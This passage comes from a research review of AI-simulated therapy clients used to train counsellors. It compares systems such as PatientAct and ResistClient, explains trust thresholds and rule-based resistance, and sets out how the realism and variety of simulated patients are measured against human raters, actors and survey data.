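PatientAct and ResistClient (Liu and colleagues' simulator) both organise their profiles around the "5Ps", which clinicians use to explain a case: the presenting problem and the predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective factors. PatientAct's published example is Sofia Ramirez, a student with a part-time job in food service who has slept badly for weeks, has crying spells and thinks about death (presenting). At 13 she told a caregiver that she was overwhelmed, and the caregiver called her dramatic (predisposing). Recently she tried to tell someone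 how bad things were, and that also went badly (precipitating). Now she only hints at her distress, withdraws if the response seems wrong, and ends up with less support (perpetuating). She came to therapy voluntarily (protective).

Unlike a label such as "resistance: high", Sofia's history gives her a reason to hold back and suggests what she would hold back and from whom, but the model still has to act on this history.

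### Rules from experienced counsellors

Roleplay-doh, also from 2024, shapes the AI patient's behaviour instead of its biography. Its premise is that counsellors know how real patients behave but not how to write prompts. A counsellor chats with a draft AI patient and praises, criticises or rewrites its replies. A language model turns each piece of feedback into a general rule that the AI patient follows from then on, such as "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance".

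Counsellors in a pilot had met so many kinds of patient that they were unsure what a "realistic" one was. Louie and colleagues therefore asked them to recreate one difficult case from memory. Twenty-five counsellors wrote 123 rules for how the AI patients should behave, some of which contradict each other. Fourteen patients had to be brief, while nine had to be muddled and conflicted. Twelve had to ask for advice, and three had to avoid looking for solutions. Some real clients are eager for advice, so this is not always a fault in an AI patient.

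In the pilot, 55 of GPT-4's 276 replies (20 percent) failed to follow the rules properly or didn't suit the conversation. GPT-4 sometimes missed part of a long rule or applied a rule at the wrong time, for example by doubting encouragement that nobody had given. In one reply, it greeted the therapist with "Hi" in the middle of a session.

To address this, the researchers had software check each reply before the trainee sees it. The software splits every rule into yes-or-no questions and adds others about coherence. It then checks the draft against the questions that apply at that point in the conversation and rewrites it if any answer is no. On 40 turns chosen because GPT-4 had made mistakes on them, this cut the share of awkward replies from 15 percent to 2.5 percent.

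The counsellors who wrote the rules found that the rules made the simulated patients more lifelike. Five of these counsellors then compared transcripts without knowing which patients had rules, and again rated the patients with rules as more lifelike, but not significantly more challenging. One explanation is that the rules mostly govern how a reply sounds. A patient can follow them by using slang, keeping replies short and hesitating for a sentence, but still go on to tell the trainee everything.

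### Training the model to resist

Liu and colleagues argue that prompts make a simulated client only superficially difficult and that the model itself has to change. They started with a Chinese collection of counselling conversations in which the clients were unrealistically compliant. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, looked for counsellor remarks likely to provoke the particular client and rewrote the client's replies to be resistant. It could also change up to three of the following turns, and it added at most one main episode of resistance per session. This produced 1,849 sessions, 1,761 of them with resistance. Each client reply has a label and a short explanation of the client's motive.

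The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate the rewritten clients, and in the second, it had to reason before replying. It identified which parts of the profile might make the client resist, then inferred how the client was feeling at that point in the conversation, and then chose a kind of reaction. Counsellors scored samples of each step and of the final reply. They also scored whether the reply matched the chosen reaction, and that score counted towards both the choice and the reply. Reinforcement learning then made highly scored reasoning more likely.

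The researchers tested when models resist by giving several of them the same counsellor turns and comparing their replies with the labels in the rewritten sessions. In the table, precision is the share of a model's resistant replies that occurred where the labels also marked resistance, and recall is the share of labelled resistance that the model reproduced.

| Model | How often it resisted | Precision | Recall |
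|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 45% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1, prompt only | 36% | 59% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B after the first stage | 39% | 64% | 74% |
| ResistClient, after both stages | 38% | 70% | 79% |

The small model with only a prompt resisted most often and at the wrong moments. A designer can easily get more resistance by asking for it, but a patient who pushes back at random is no better for training than one who never does, because what the trainee says doesn't affect whether either one resists.

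The comparison favours ResistClient, because it learned when to resist from the same dataset that supplied the labels. The resistance in that dataset is also a language model's portrayal, guided by a theory and checked by counsellors. The same four counsellors did all the human work, from correcting the labels to judging the finished system, so their shared view of what a difficult client is like influenced the whole project.

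In full sessions with an AI counsellor, 61 percent of ResistClient's replies were cooperative, compared with 88 percent for Patient-Ψ. A third system, ConsistentMI, got 62 percent just by setting the client's receptivity low, though its resistance was repetitive. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat a lower figure as a greater challenge for the counsellor, but they give no figure for real clients, so we can't tell from this test whether 61 percent is too high or too low.

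### How PatientAct decides what to say

PatientAct leaves the model unchanged and controls what information the model receives at each turn. A fixed part of the client's profile is always in the prompt. It contains what a client would present anyway, such as age, occupation, the current problem, and what they want and fear from a therapist. The software splits the rest of the profile into separate memories.

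Each memory has a threshold, the level of trust the client needs before sharing it. Trust runs from 1.0, where the client refuses to engage, to 4.0, where they discuss their deepest concerns without avoidance. GPT-5.4 sets the thresholds in advance, with low ones for observable facts that carry no shame, such as missed work, and high ones for memories that reveal how the client sees themselves. Each memory also has a few topic tags and a marker for whether the client becomes uncomfortable when someone approaches it too soon.

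When the trainee writes something, the software goes through these steps:

1. It compares the message with the topic tags. If a memory is relevant and trust has reached its threshold, the memory becomes available. If trust is too low and the memory is an uncomfortable one, the software notes only that the conversation is near a sensitive area.
2. It chooses an emotional reaction from seven, including understood, hopeful, challenged, scared and misunderstood, and rates it low, moderate or high.
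3. It chooses one of eight behaviours, such as giving a brief answer, telling a story, exploring a feeling or resisting. Strong emotion and low trust make resistance likely. After two or more open replies in a row, the client tends to pull back.
4. If the client resists, it chooses the form. The client may say very little, change the subject, stay on the surface, intellectualise, become hostile, become defensive, or agree with everything without engaging.
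5. It attaches these choices to the trainee's message, and the model writes a reply, usually of one to three sentences.
6. It judges how the exchange affected trust and changes the level for the next turn.

The last form of resistance in step 4 looks much like over-cooperation, but this client agrees in order to avoid disclosing anything, whereas an over-cooperative patient tells the trainee everything. Patient-Ψ's eager-to-please style and one of ResistClient's resistance types are similar. Trainees need to meet such clients because they can easily mistake an agreeable session for a successful one.

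The arithmetic of trust is simple. Every session starts at 2.5, and after each exchange

new trust = old trust + change

where the change is 0, 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction and the total stays between 1.0 and 4.0. The usual change is 0. An ordinary follow-up question or empathic reflection leaves trust where it was. Trust rises when the trainee respects a change of subject, accurately names something the client hasn't said, or sits with discomfort instead of hurrying past it. It falls when the trainee pushes too hard, offers a technique uninvited, misses resistance or sounds scripted.

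### One memory, nine exchanges

Suppose Sofia's memory of the caregiver who called her dramatic has a threshold of 3.5. The conversation below is invented, but the starting level and the steps come from PatientAct.

| Exchange | What the trainee does | Change | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how she has been sleeping | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Asks whether she has ever told anyone how bad it gets | 0 | 2.5 |
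| 3 | Goes along with her change of subject | +0.25 | 2.75 |
| 4 | Observes that she seems to be testing how much is safe to say | +0.5 | 3.25 |
| 5 | Says that most students feel like this around exams | −0.5 | 2.75 |
| 6 | Admits that this missed the point | +0.25 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Lets her be upset without rushing to reassure her | +0.25 | 3.25 |
| 8 | Picks up the shame behind something she said | +0.25 | 3.5 |
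| 9 | Asks again whether she has ever told anyone | 0 | 3.5 |

Sofia answers the question about sleep because talking about poor sleep requires little trust. The second question touches on her memory of what happened when she was 13, and her trust is a full point too low for her to discuss it. The software therefore withholds the memory from the model that writes her reply and instructs it to resist, so she says "never mind" and talks about work. By the ninth exchange, her trust is high enough for her to answer the same question, but she still might not, because the software may choose another behaviour for that turn.

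The trainee's dismissive remark about exams lowers Sofia's trust in the fifth exchange, because she expects people to think she is exaggerating and the remark confirms it. If the trainee had instead said something that raised trust by 0.25, the memory would have been available in the sixth exchange, three exchanges earlier than it was.

Sofia could be harder than this because her profile gives her a disorganised attachment style, meaning she both wants and fears closeness. PatientAct allows such clients to lose trust even after a good exchange. Avoidant clients gain trust slowly and dislike pressure, while anxious clients lose trust at any sign of rejection.

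### Where the trust scale comes from

PatientAct took its scale from *Trust Modeling in Counseling Conversations* (Srivastava, Shaik and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, annotators read transcripts of 212 counselling sessions and gave each client utterance one of seven levels, from 1 to 4 in half steps. Agreement between annotators was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.77 after the researchers added the half steps and explained how to treat digressions.

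These annotations support the idea that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. The annotators recorded 342 rises in trust and 162 falls. The rises averaged 0.5, the smallest step the scale allows, while the falls averaged about 1.0 and sometimes reached 2.0.

*PatientAct* cites this asymmetry and claims to adopt it, but its published steps are the same size in both directions, so the asymmetry can come only from how often the model chooses each step. If the remark about exams had made Sofia drop a full point, the average fall in the transcripts, the trainee would have had to wait until the eleventh exchange.

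Real clients' trust also changes less often. In the transcripts it typically stayed at one level for eight or nine utterances, whereas Sofia's changed in six exchanges out of nine. At the transcripts' pace, a client who started at 2.5 might need about 17 utterances to reach 3.5, and the PatientAct team's test sessions lasted only 15 turns. A faster pace may be sensible in an exercise that has to fit into a class, but it could also teach trainees to expect clients to confide sooner than real ones do, which is a milder version of the original problem.

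Srivastava and colleagues set the starting level at 2.5 by convention, as a neutral midpoint, because the annotators knew nothing about the client before the first line. The most common level in the transcripts was 2.0.

A deeper difficulty with the scale is that the annotators inferred trust from how openly clients talked and whether they stayed on the subject, whereas in PatientAct trust determines how openly the client talks. The transcripts show that openness rises and falls during a session, but they can't show that a hidden quantity called trust controls it, or that the trainee behaviours on PatientAct's list change it. Some people tell a stranger what they would never tell a therapist they like, and some who trust their therapist completely still keep quiet because they are ashamed or fear what will happen if they mention suicide.

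The list of what raises and lowers trust also assumes a first therapy session in which the client sets the pace. A crisis-line volunteer may have to ask about suicide within minutes, and software that treats pushing for disclosure as a mistake could penalise the right question. Sofia's thoughts of death are part of her presenting problem, so they are in the fixed part of the prompt and she can mention them to anyone. In training for a crisis service, the trainee may need to practise uncovering such thoughts. Anyone adapting the design would have to reconsider which disclosures should depend on a threshold of trust.

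PatientAct also leaves out clients with a secure attachment style, partly because a language model's normal cooperativeness already resembles it. About one person in five was secure in the study of clinical groups from which PatientAct takes its proportions.

### Choosing among 672 behaviours

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system still in development in Bangalore for practising with patients who are suicidal, hallucinating or otherwise hard to interview. It also uses trust thresholds, but each hidden fact has a second condition that depends on the situation and on what the psychiatrist does. For example, a patient might mention hearing voices only if trust is high enough and the psychiatrist asks about unusual experiences without alarm. A trainee who is warm but never asks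 would learn nothing, and a risk assessment with a real patient can fail in the same way.

The other difference is in how the system chooses behaviour. It combines seven feelings, four attitudes to the clinician, eight kinds of reply and three strengths:

7 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 672 possible settings

A language model made this choice at first, but that was slow and expensive. The researchers replaced it with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which option tends to earn the highest reward in a given situation. After each reply, automatic checks and a language model score how well it suited the patient and the conversation, and the score is the reward. While the algorithm is learning, it ranks the settings by

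score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty

where α controls how strongly it favours settings it has seldom tried. It then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores.

The system could improve with use, including from clinicians' feedback. But the algorithm learns whatever the scoring rewards, so if a language model does the scoring, its bias toward certain kinds of patient may return. The scoring also considers whether a reply suitably challenges the clinician, which can conflict with realism because real patients don't choose their replies to teach. Random choices are also a problem for examinations, where a standardized patient has to treat every candidate alike. Mohta and colleagues have proposed the design but not yet reported results.

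### Remembering the last session

Therapy usually takes more than one session, and a counsellor often begins by asking how last week's plan went. A model without a record of last week will invent an answer. *AnnaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving a simulated client three kinds of memory. The current conversation is always in the prompt. To cover the time since the last session, the software has the client fill in questionnaires about mood and functioning, and picks a recent event that suits the client's age and circumstances. The software also stores older sessions, and after each turn a separate component checks whether the counsellor has referred to one of them and, if so, retrieves the relevant passage.

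AnnaAgent also changes the client within a session. Before the session, it writes a series of stages in how the client understands their own problem, and it moves to the next stage when the conversation seems ready. It predicts the client's next emotion from the conversation, then shifts the prediction at random, usually to a similar emotion. This keeps the client's mood from being flat, but part of the change is unrelated to what the trainee does. In the case of the woman on eggshells, AnnaAgent's client was emotional throughout and never resisted.

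The developers call their memory system rudimentary. It retrieves facts but doesn't track trust, so it can't represent a client who comes back warier because the last session ended badly. The PatientAct developers want their system to support several sessions, and its trust level would be easy to carry from one to the next.

### What voice adds

Most of these systems work in writing. This suits volunteers on text-based crisis lines, whose real contacts also type their messages. Therapists and telephone counsellors lose a great deal, because "I'm fine" looks the same in text whether the person means it, is angry or is close to tears. Louie and colleagues list tone, facial expression and posture among the things that text leaves out, and Srivastava and colleagues' annotators had to judge trust without hearing anyone speak.

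The Bangalore system lets the psychiatrist talk aloud and answers through a speaking avatar, but its language model works only with text. Software first transcribes the psychiatrist's speech, so "take your time" should have the same effect whether the psychiatrist says it gently or while looking at the clock. The patient's reply also leaves the model as plain text, so a frightened patient may speak in an even voice unless the designers pass the chosen feeling on to the speech program.

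Speech also makes a delay of a few seconds matter more than it would in a typed chat. Psychiatrists listen for a pause after a question about suicide, and a trainee can't tell whether the simulated patient is hesitating or the software is still working.

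## How the realism of one portrayal is judged

Designers use trust thresholds, behavioural rules and retraining to make AI patients more realistic, then have to check whether these methods worked. Trainers who work with actors have long had the same problem. They ask observers to rate the performance, check it against the script, or send the actor to a working clinician as a real patient and see whether the clinician notices. An actor or a model can pass all these tests while reacting the same way to skilled and clumsy interviewers.

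### Rating an actor

The Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients is a checklist for scoring how authentic an actor seems in a consultation and how good the actor's feedback is afterwards. *Assessing simulated patients in an educational setting* (2004) describes a test of it at a medical school, where 152 students and their teachers returned 398 completed checklists. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the items on a scale agree with one another, was 0.73. For a scale with k items,

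α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total, and alpha is 0. Alpha approaches 1 as the items rise and fall together. A value of 0.73 is respectable, but it shows only that the items have something in common, which may not be realism. The developers also calculated that judging one actor reliably takes 12 completed checklists, so an AI patient's score may be unreliable when it comes from only one to three raters per conversation.

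For psychotherapy, Ay, Weck and Kühne (2019) published a rating form in *Authentizität von Patientendarstellungen (APD)*. Raters use a scale from 0 to 3 to show how far they agree with ten statements about the portrayal, such as that the person describes the symptoms of the disorder appropriately. The scores correlated strongly with those on an established medical scale (0.82, where 1 is perfect). In *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, Kühne, Heinze and Weck (2020), from the same Potsdam group, planned to have independent raters check the actors' authenticity before a trial of training methods began, as a safeguard against mistaking the effects of poor acting for those of poor training.

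In a randomized trial reported in *The authenticity of simulated patients in psychotherapy training and research* (Ay-Bryson, 2021), student actors who received a detailed role description, including the patient's feelings and nonverbal behaviour, came across as more authentic than those who received only basic information. The result doesn't mean that actors should recite lines, because the trial varied how much they knew about the patient, and an actor who knows more has more to improvise with. Language models seem to differ from actors, since an AI patient whose prompt contains the whole profile tends to reveal too much of it.

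Accuracy against the script is easier to score than authenticity. An observer lists the facts the actor should give, watches a recording, and counts how many the actor got right when asked. Examiners need this check because a wrong answer from the actor can cost a candidate marks. But an actor can get every fact right and still sound unnatural, as if reading a case report.

Accuracy to the script can also make a portrayal less realistic. Piot and colleagues describe a direct conflict between a rigidly scripted portrayal and a realistic one, which has to adapt to the conversation. Suppose the script says the patient has stopped taking her medication, and a candidate asks about it in a scornful tone. An actor who conceals the fact may be behaving as a real patient would, but an assessor using a simple fact checklist would mark this as an error.

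### Visits in disguise

Observers who fill in rating forms usually know they are judging a performance, but a clinician who sees a disguised actor during an ordinary working day isn't warned.

In an American study of how drug advertising affects the treatment of depression, 18 actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care physicians in 2003 and 2004. They portrayed either major depression or an adjustment disorder, a difficult reaction to a stressful event. Within two weeks of each visit, the physician reported on a form whether they suspected the patient was an actor. In 12.8 percent of the visits, the physician had correctly identified the actor before or during the appointment. Counting only unambiguous detection lowers the rate to 5 percent, and counting any degree of suspicion raises it to 23.6 percent.

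Detection rates therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten college students consulted Chinese doctors online, pretending to have hives or a child with diarrhoea. The researchers put the detection rate at zero because no doctor voiced any suspicion, but doctors have little reason to voice it when the person might be a genuine patient. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found three studies with detection rates of about 3 percent. Of the 128 articles in *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025), 48 had no information on detection.

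A low detection rate is good evidence that the actors were convincing enough for a routine appointment. It is weaker evidence that they were accurate, because a doctor who sees genuine patients all day needs a strong reason to suspect that one is an actor. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine patients whom doctors take for actors. Suspicion may also affect how doctors treat the actors. The American physicians rarely thought their suspicions had affected what they did, but they referred actors to mental health specialists more often when they were highly suspicious.

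### Authentic and valid portrayals

Psychiatrists also worry that a portrayal can fool people and still be wrong. Piot and colleagues distinguish an authentic portrayal, which observers can't tell from a real patient, from a valid one, which can support sound learning. Authenticity depends on the observer, and inexperienced students most need an accurate portrayal but are least able to recognize one. A slightly caricatured depressed patient, with none of the ambivalence and inner conflict of a real one, may seem authentic to a student who has met few depressed people, but not to an experienced psychiatrist.

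In the pilot study *Can Psychotherapy Trainees Distinguish Standardized Patients From Real Patients?*, Ay-Bryson's group had four actors with two days of training and two real patients with depression each talk to the same therapist. Twenty-eight raters, nearly all first-year trainees, watched five minutes of each conversation without being told that some of the people were acting. On average, they scored the actors 2.10 out of 3 for authenticity and the patients 2.01. An actor got the highest score, and one of the real patients got the lowest.

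On average, the trainees put the chance that they were watching a real patient at 51 percent for the actors and 55 percent for the patients, which suggests they were more unsure than convinced. The actors may have been excellent, or five minutes may have been too short for beginners to tell. Two patients are also too few to represent depressed people in general. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on the result and recommend larger studies designed to test equivalence.

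Experienced judges do somewhat better. In a study by Wündrich and colleagues, cited in the pilot paper, psychiatrists judged whether each person they had seen was an actor or a patient, and could also answer that they were unsure. They failed to detect the actor in 70 of 114 cases, although they rated the actors as less authentic than the patients overall. They also rated the actors' cases as more typical, with symptoms that students would find more obvious. A textbook case may suit a beginner's first interview, but someone who has practised only on such cases may not recognise depression in a patient who jokes, complains of back pain and insists that everything is fine.

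Authenticity has a value of its own. In a study by Krahn and colleagues, also cited in the pilot, students usually recognised the actors, who had improvised from an outline after a single training session. Of the students who believed a patient was an actor, 91 percent felt less empathy for that patient. Making AI patients more convincing can't avoid this problem, because trainees already know they are talking to an AI.

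### A rating form for AI patients

For AI patients, developers have mostly adapted the rating scale. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, publish one of the most detailed, the Mental Health Simulated Patient Quality Form. An expert rates nine qualities from 1 to 5:

1. Fidelity to the source case, including its severity, its timing and the symptoms the patient does not have.
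2. Clinical coherence, meaning that symptoms, feelings and behaviour fit together and develop plausibly.
3. A coherent character with a believable life, as opposed to a collection of facts.
4. Language like a patient's, not like that of a clinician, a case summary or an AI assistant.
5. Realistic emotion and behaviour, including hesitation and guardedness.
6. Realistic disclosure, uncertainty and insight.
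7. Natural responses that adapt to the interviewer's questions.
8. Cultural and social authenticity without stereotypes.
9. Overall authenticity.

The core score is the average of the first eight items. The expert also marks yes or no for each of five possible faults: contradicting the case, inventing important clinical facts, oversharing or showing too much insight, sounding artificial or out of role, and portraying a culture implausibly. These items cover the tests for actors. Fidelity to the case corresponds to accuracy against the script, and the last item corresponds to authenticity as judged by an expert.

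Mohammadi and colleagues used the form to compare two ways of turning a psychiatric case into an AI patient. One gave the model the raw case and told it to play the patient. The other, PsyCPG, turned the case into a life story and a list of facts, each marked with how readily the patient should reveal it. Two psychologists each interviewed all 30 cases once in Persian, half in each version, without knowing which version they had.

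The average score rose from 3.83 with the raw case to 4.50 with PsyCPG. The faults the psychologists recorded show more specifically what improved. Oversharing fell from 11 of the 30 raw-case interviews to 3 of the PsyCPG ones, and artificial language fell from 12 to 2. The psychologists conducted the interviews themselves, so they could probe a suspicious answer, unlike the psychiatrists who judged PARRY from transcripts.

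The form is new, and nobody has yet established its reliability. Only one psychologist rated each conversation, so the study can't show whether two experts would have agreed.

The psychologists also wrote down their diagnosis before they saw the original case. Their first choice matched the original diagnosis in 24 of the raw-case interviews and 29 of the PsyCPG ones. This is a useful check that the illness is still recognizable after the case is turned into a character. But nearly perfect recognition could also mean that the patients are too typical, like Wündrich's actors. PsyCPG's developers acknowledge that the information about the diagnosis they use to fill out the profile can introduce clues. The ratings don't show whether a high score reflects accuracy or caricature.

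### Comparison with human transcripts

Instead of asking for an impression, researchers can measure some feature of the AI patient's speech and compare it with real conversations. Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026), in *MyMentorLLM*, did this with emotion. They generated 2,100 simulated therapy sessions in Italian, with language models playing both patient and therapist, and compared them with 212 transcripts of human counselling in English. Software counted the words associated with each of eight emotions, such as fear, sadness and trust, and compared each count with counts from random samples of emotional words:

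z = (observed count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

A z above 1.96 means the speaker expressed the emotion more than expected by chance, and a z below −1.96 means less than expected. The simulated patients' emotions suited their diagnoses, and the therapists mirrored those emotions, as human therapists did.

This method doesn't depend on a rater's taste, and it can reveal when a patient sounds natural but is implausibly cheerful. Rizzi and colleagues treat the human transcripts as only a rough benchmark, because they are in another language and aren't sorted by diagnosis. They also come from YouTube, where people who agree to appear may not talk like ordinary clients.

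Emotional vocabulary is only one part of a conversation. A patient who confides everything in the first minute could use the same emotional words as one who takes forty minutes. Rizzi and colleagues themselves warn against mistaking a plausible conversation for psychological fidelity.

### People and a model judge the same clients

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model rate the portrayals. *PatientAct* is a good test of this shortcut because it used both expert and model raters. Its developers wrote 40 clinical situations, half about depression and half about anxiety, and ran each one through their own simulator and three others: Patient-Ψ, AnnaAgent and ConsistentMI. GPT-4o played every client. Each client talked to the same AI therapist for 15 turns, which produced 160 conversations.

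Ten people with a background in psychology rated 80 of these conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. Three people rated each conversation. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 using the same guidelines. The table compares PatientAct's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of the best of the other three simulators.

| Quality | PatientAct, human raters | Best rival, human raters | PatientAct, GPT-5.4 | Best rival, GPT-5.4 |
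|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.37 | 3.98 | 4.35 | 4.40 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.65 | 4.42 | 4.60 |
| Quality of resistance | 3.82 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 3.83 |
| Emotional authenticity | 4.15 | 3.83 | 4.17 | 4.12 |
| Behavioural realism | 4.15 | 3.52 | 3.85 | 3.60 |

The human raters preferred PatientAct on all five qualities. Its largest leads were 0.67 points for resistance and 0.63 for behavioural realism. On the resistance scale, 3 means the client pushes back in a formulaic way and 4 means the resistance is convincing, so PatientAct's lead was about two-thirds of the difference between those ratings. The raters agreed only moderately, at 0.41 to 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The coherence score covers just 15 turns, too few to show whether a character stays coherent in a long conversation.

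GPT-5.4 ranked Patient-Ψ first for coherence and disclosure, and ConsistentMI first for resistance. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of the human raters, from 0.09 to 0.37 depending on the quality rated. PatientAct's developers suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour writing close to its own model family's default style, since GPT-4o comes from the same company. They also think ConsistentMI's more structured resistance may be easier for a model to recognise.

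In one test, the model answered directly from the memories available to it, without the steps that choose the client's emotional reaction, behaviour and form of resistance. GPT-5.4 rated this simpler version higher than the full system on all five qualities. Human raters rated it lower on all five, and their score for resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.98. A team with only GPT-5.4's ratings would probably have discarded those steps, which made the clients resist convincingly.

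The human ratings could still be wrong. The raters had backgrounds in psychology but were not necessarily experienced therapists, and Piot and colleagues' warning about caricature applies to them too. Even so, a developer who wants to use a model as judge should first check that it agrees with experienced clinicians on the quality being judged. In PatientAct's case the model did not agree, even though it had the same written guidelines as the human raters.

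### What a plausibility rating leaves out

All these ratings concern how believable a patient is in one conversation. A single transcript can't show response contingency, which is how the patient would have reacted if the trainee had behaved differently. For example, the PatientAct character Sofia Ramirez, a student with thoughts of death, should withdraw if a trainee tells her that most students feel like this around exams. A rater who reads only her conversation with a tactful therapist can't tell whether she would.

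*PatientAct* claims that the same profile can produce quite different sessions depending on how the therapist behaves. Its evaluation doesn't test this, because all the clients met the same AI therapist, whose instructions ruled out some of the mistakes that are supposed to reduce trust. The raters were also told to ignore the therapist's quality. That is sensible for judging the client's acting, but it means the ratings can't show whether the client responded to the therapist's skill.

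The marking guidelines may even reward the wrong behaviour. For full marks on resistance, a client's pushback must be "unpredictable in timing", and the client must keep up their defences on core issues despite the therapist's repeated attempts. A client who resisted at random might do well on the first requirement, and one who never opened up to anybody might do well on the second. The guidelines for disclosure are better, since the top mark requires deeper sharing to follow moments that build trust. Mohammadi and colleagues' form also has an item on adapting to the interviewer's questions, but a patient can adapt to the subject of every question without responding to how kindly or skilfully the interviewer asks it.

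A rating can miss a lot, as an invented example shows. Two AI patients each have ten conversations with a skilled trainee and ten with a clumsy one. In each conversation, the patient may or may not reveal suicidal thoughts.

| | Reveals it to the skilled trainee | Reveals it to the clumsy trainee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 60 percentage points |
| Patient B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

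All 40 of these conversations could be believable, because real people sometimes confide in a clumsy listener or keep quiet with a skilled one. Raters reading one transcript at a time could give both patients full marks, but only Patient A gives a trainee any reason to improve. Detecting the difference requires varying the trainee's skill, keeping the patient the same and repeating the conversation often enough to average out chance. Rating conversations one by one also can't show whether a set of AI patients differ from each other as real patients do.

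Some existing work comes close to such a test. Liu and colleagues checked whether models resisted at the right moments, but didn't give the same client a better and a worse version of each counsellor remark. Rizzi and colleagues told their simulated patients to open up when the therapist validated their feelings and to become defensive, or even leave, when the therapist was intrusive or dismissive. But the simulated trainee's instructions were the same throughout, so their comparison doesn't show how well the patients followed this rule.

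A larger difference between what the AI patient reveals to skilled and clumsy interviewers isn't always more realistic. A patient who answers every good reflection with a confession would be as unrealistic as one who confesses to everybody. Trained actors could provide a standard. If they played the same cases with the same interviewers, researchers could check whether the interviewer's skill affects what the AI patient reveals about as much as it affects what an actor reveals.

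## Whether AI patients differ from one another as real patients do

A trainee who practises on ten depressed AI patients may find each one believable but still come away with a narrow idea of depression if all ten sleep badly, feel low, eat poorly and blame themselves to about the same degree. Real patients who are equally ill have different symptoms. One sleeps badly and has lost interest in things, while another sleeps well but feels worthless and can't concentrate.

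*TalkDep* (2025) presented 12 personas with depression ranging from minimal to severe. Two clinical psychologists who had no part in the design rated the personas 3.92 out of 5 on average. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 language models played the same 12 personas and filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety. Their answers varied 1.6 to 4.8 times less than those of real people.

### Comparing people with the same score

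In the main experiment, each model received a shorter, one-line profile, such as a person living with moderately severe depression, and completed the PHQ-9 in character. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each severity, and again with a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. They compared the results with the answers of 41,714 adults in NHANES, a US national health survey.

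Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading because a person's total limits how their answers can vary. Everyone who scores 27 on the PHQ-9, for example, has answered 3 to all nine questions. A group of very ill AI patients would therefore look uniform next to a mostly healthy population even if the models simulated patients perfectly. The researchers avoided this by comparing each simulated response only with those of real people who had the same total. Any remaining difference is in which symptoms make up the score.

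To measure diversity, they took two responses with the same total, a and b, and added up the differences between them, ignoring the sign:

difference = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₉ − b₉|

Diversity is the average difference over many such pairs. In this invented example, all four people score 12.

| Symptom | Real person A | Real person B | AI patient C | AI patient D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
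| Low mood | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Appetite problems | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling worthless | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor concentration | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B differ by 8 points, while C and D differ by only 2. The actual results showed a similar pattern. The average difference was 8.7 among people with totals from 10 to 14, and 1.3 for the typical model.

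The measure takes each symptom separately, so it can't show whether symptoms occur together as they do in real patients. Among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired, and this link was weaker in all 17 models. When the researchers added random noise to the models' answers until they varied as much as real ones, the combinations of symptoms became even less realistic. A designer could therefore pass a test of diversity by adding random noise, without making any patient more realistic.

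### How much variety a short profile allows

Information theory measures variety in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and two bits are enough to choose among four. A profile that only names one of four severities therefore carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

This limits how much a set of AI patients can differ:

1. Differences between their answers have two possible sources, the profile and chance.
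2. The profile can't contribute more information than it contains, which is at most 2 bits.
3. Chance can't contribute more than the randomness of the nine answers added together.

So

variety of the answers ≤ 2 bits + randomness of answer 1 + … + randomness of answer 9

If a model always gave the same answers to the same profile, all the randomness terms would be zero. A thousand AI patients would then produce at most four different sets of answers, one for each severity level.

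The models' answers vary, but not by much. A question with four possible answers allows up to 2 bits of randomness. The models averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits per question, while real people with the same totals averaged between 1.15 and 1.51. Over nine questions, the limit for a single profile is equivalent to about 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers for the models, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

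A longer profile raises the limit on how much simulated patients can differ. The researchers also used 400 intake forms for invented counselling clients, from a collection called CACTUS. Choosing among 400 forms takes about 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. But only 43 to 68 percent of the models' PHQ-9 responses for these clients were distinct, compared with 97 or 98 percent for real people with the same totals. Little of the information in the profiles affected the symptoms. A divorce and a stressful job don't determine whether somebody loses their appetite or can't stop eating, so the models had to choose, and they mostly chose the typical answer.

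### Why "moderate" comes out too ill

That is roughly the researchers' explanation, which they call the average-patient hypothesis. Given a condition and a severity, a model answers each question at the level typical for them. On the PHQ-9, every question concerns a core symptom of depression, so "moderate" becomes level 2, "more than half the days", for all nine:

9 × 2 = 18

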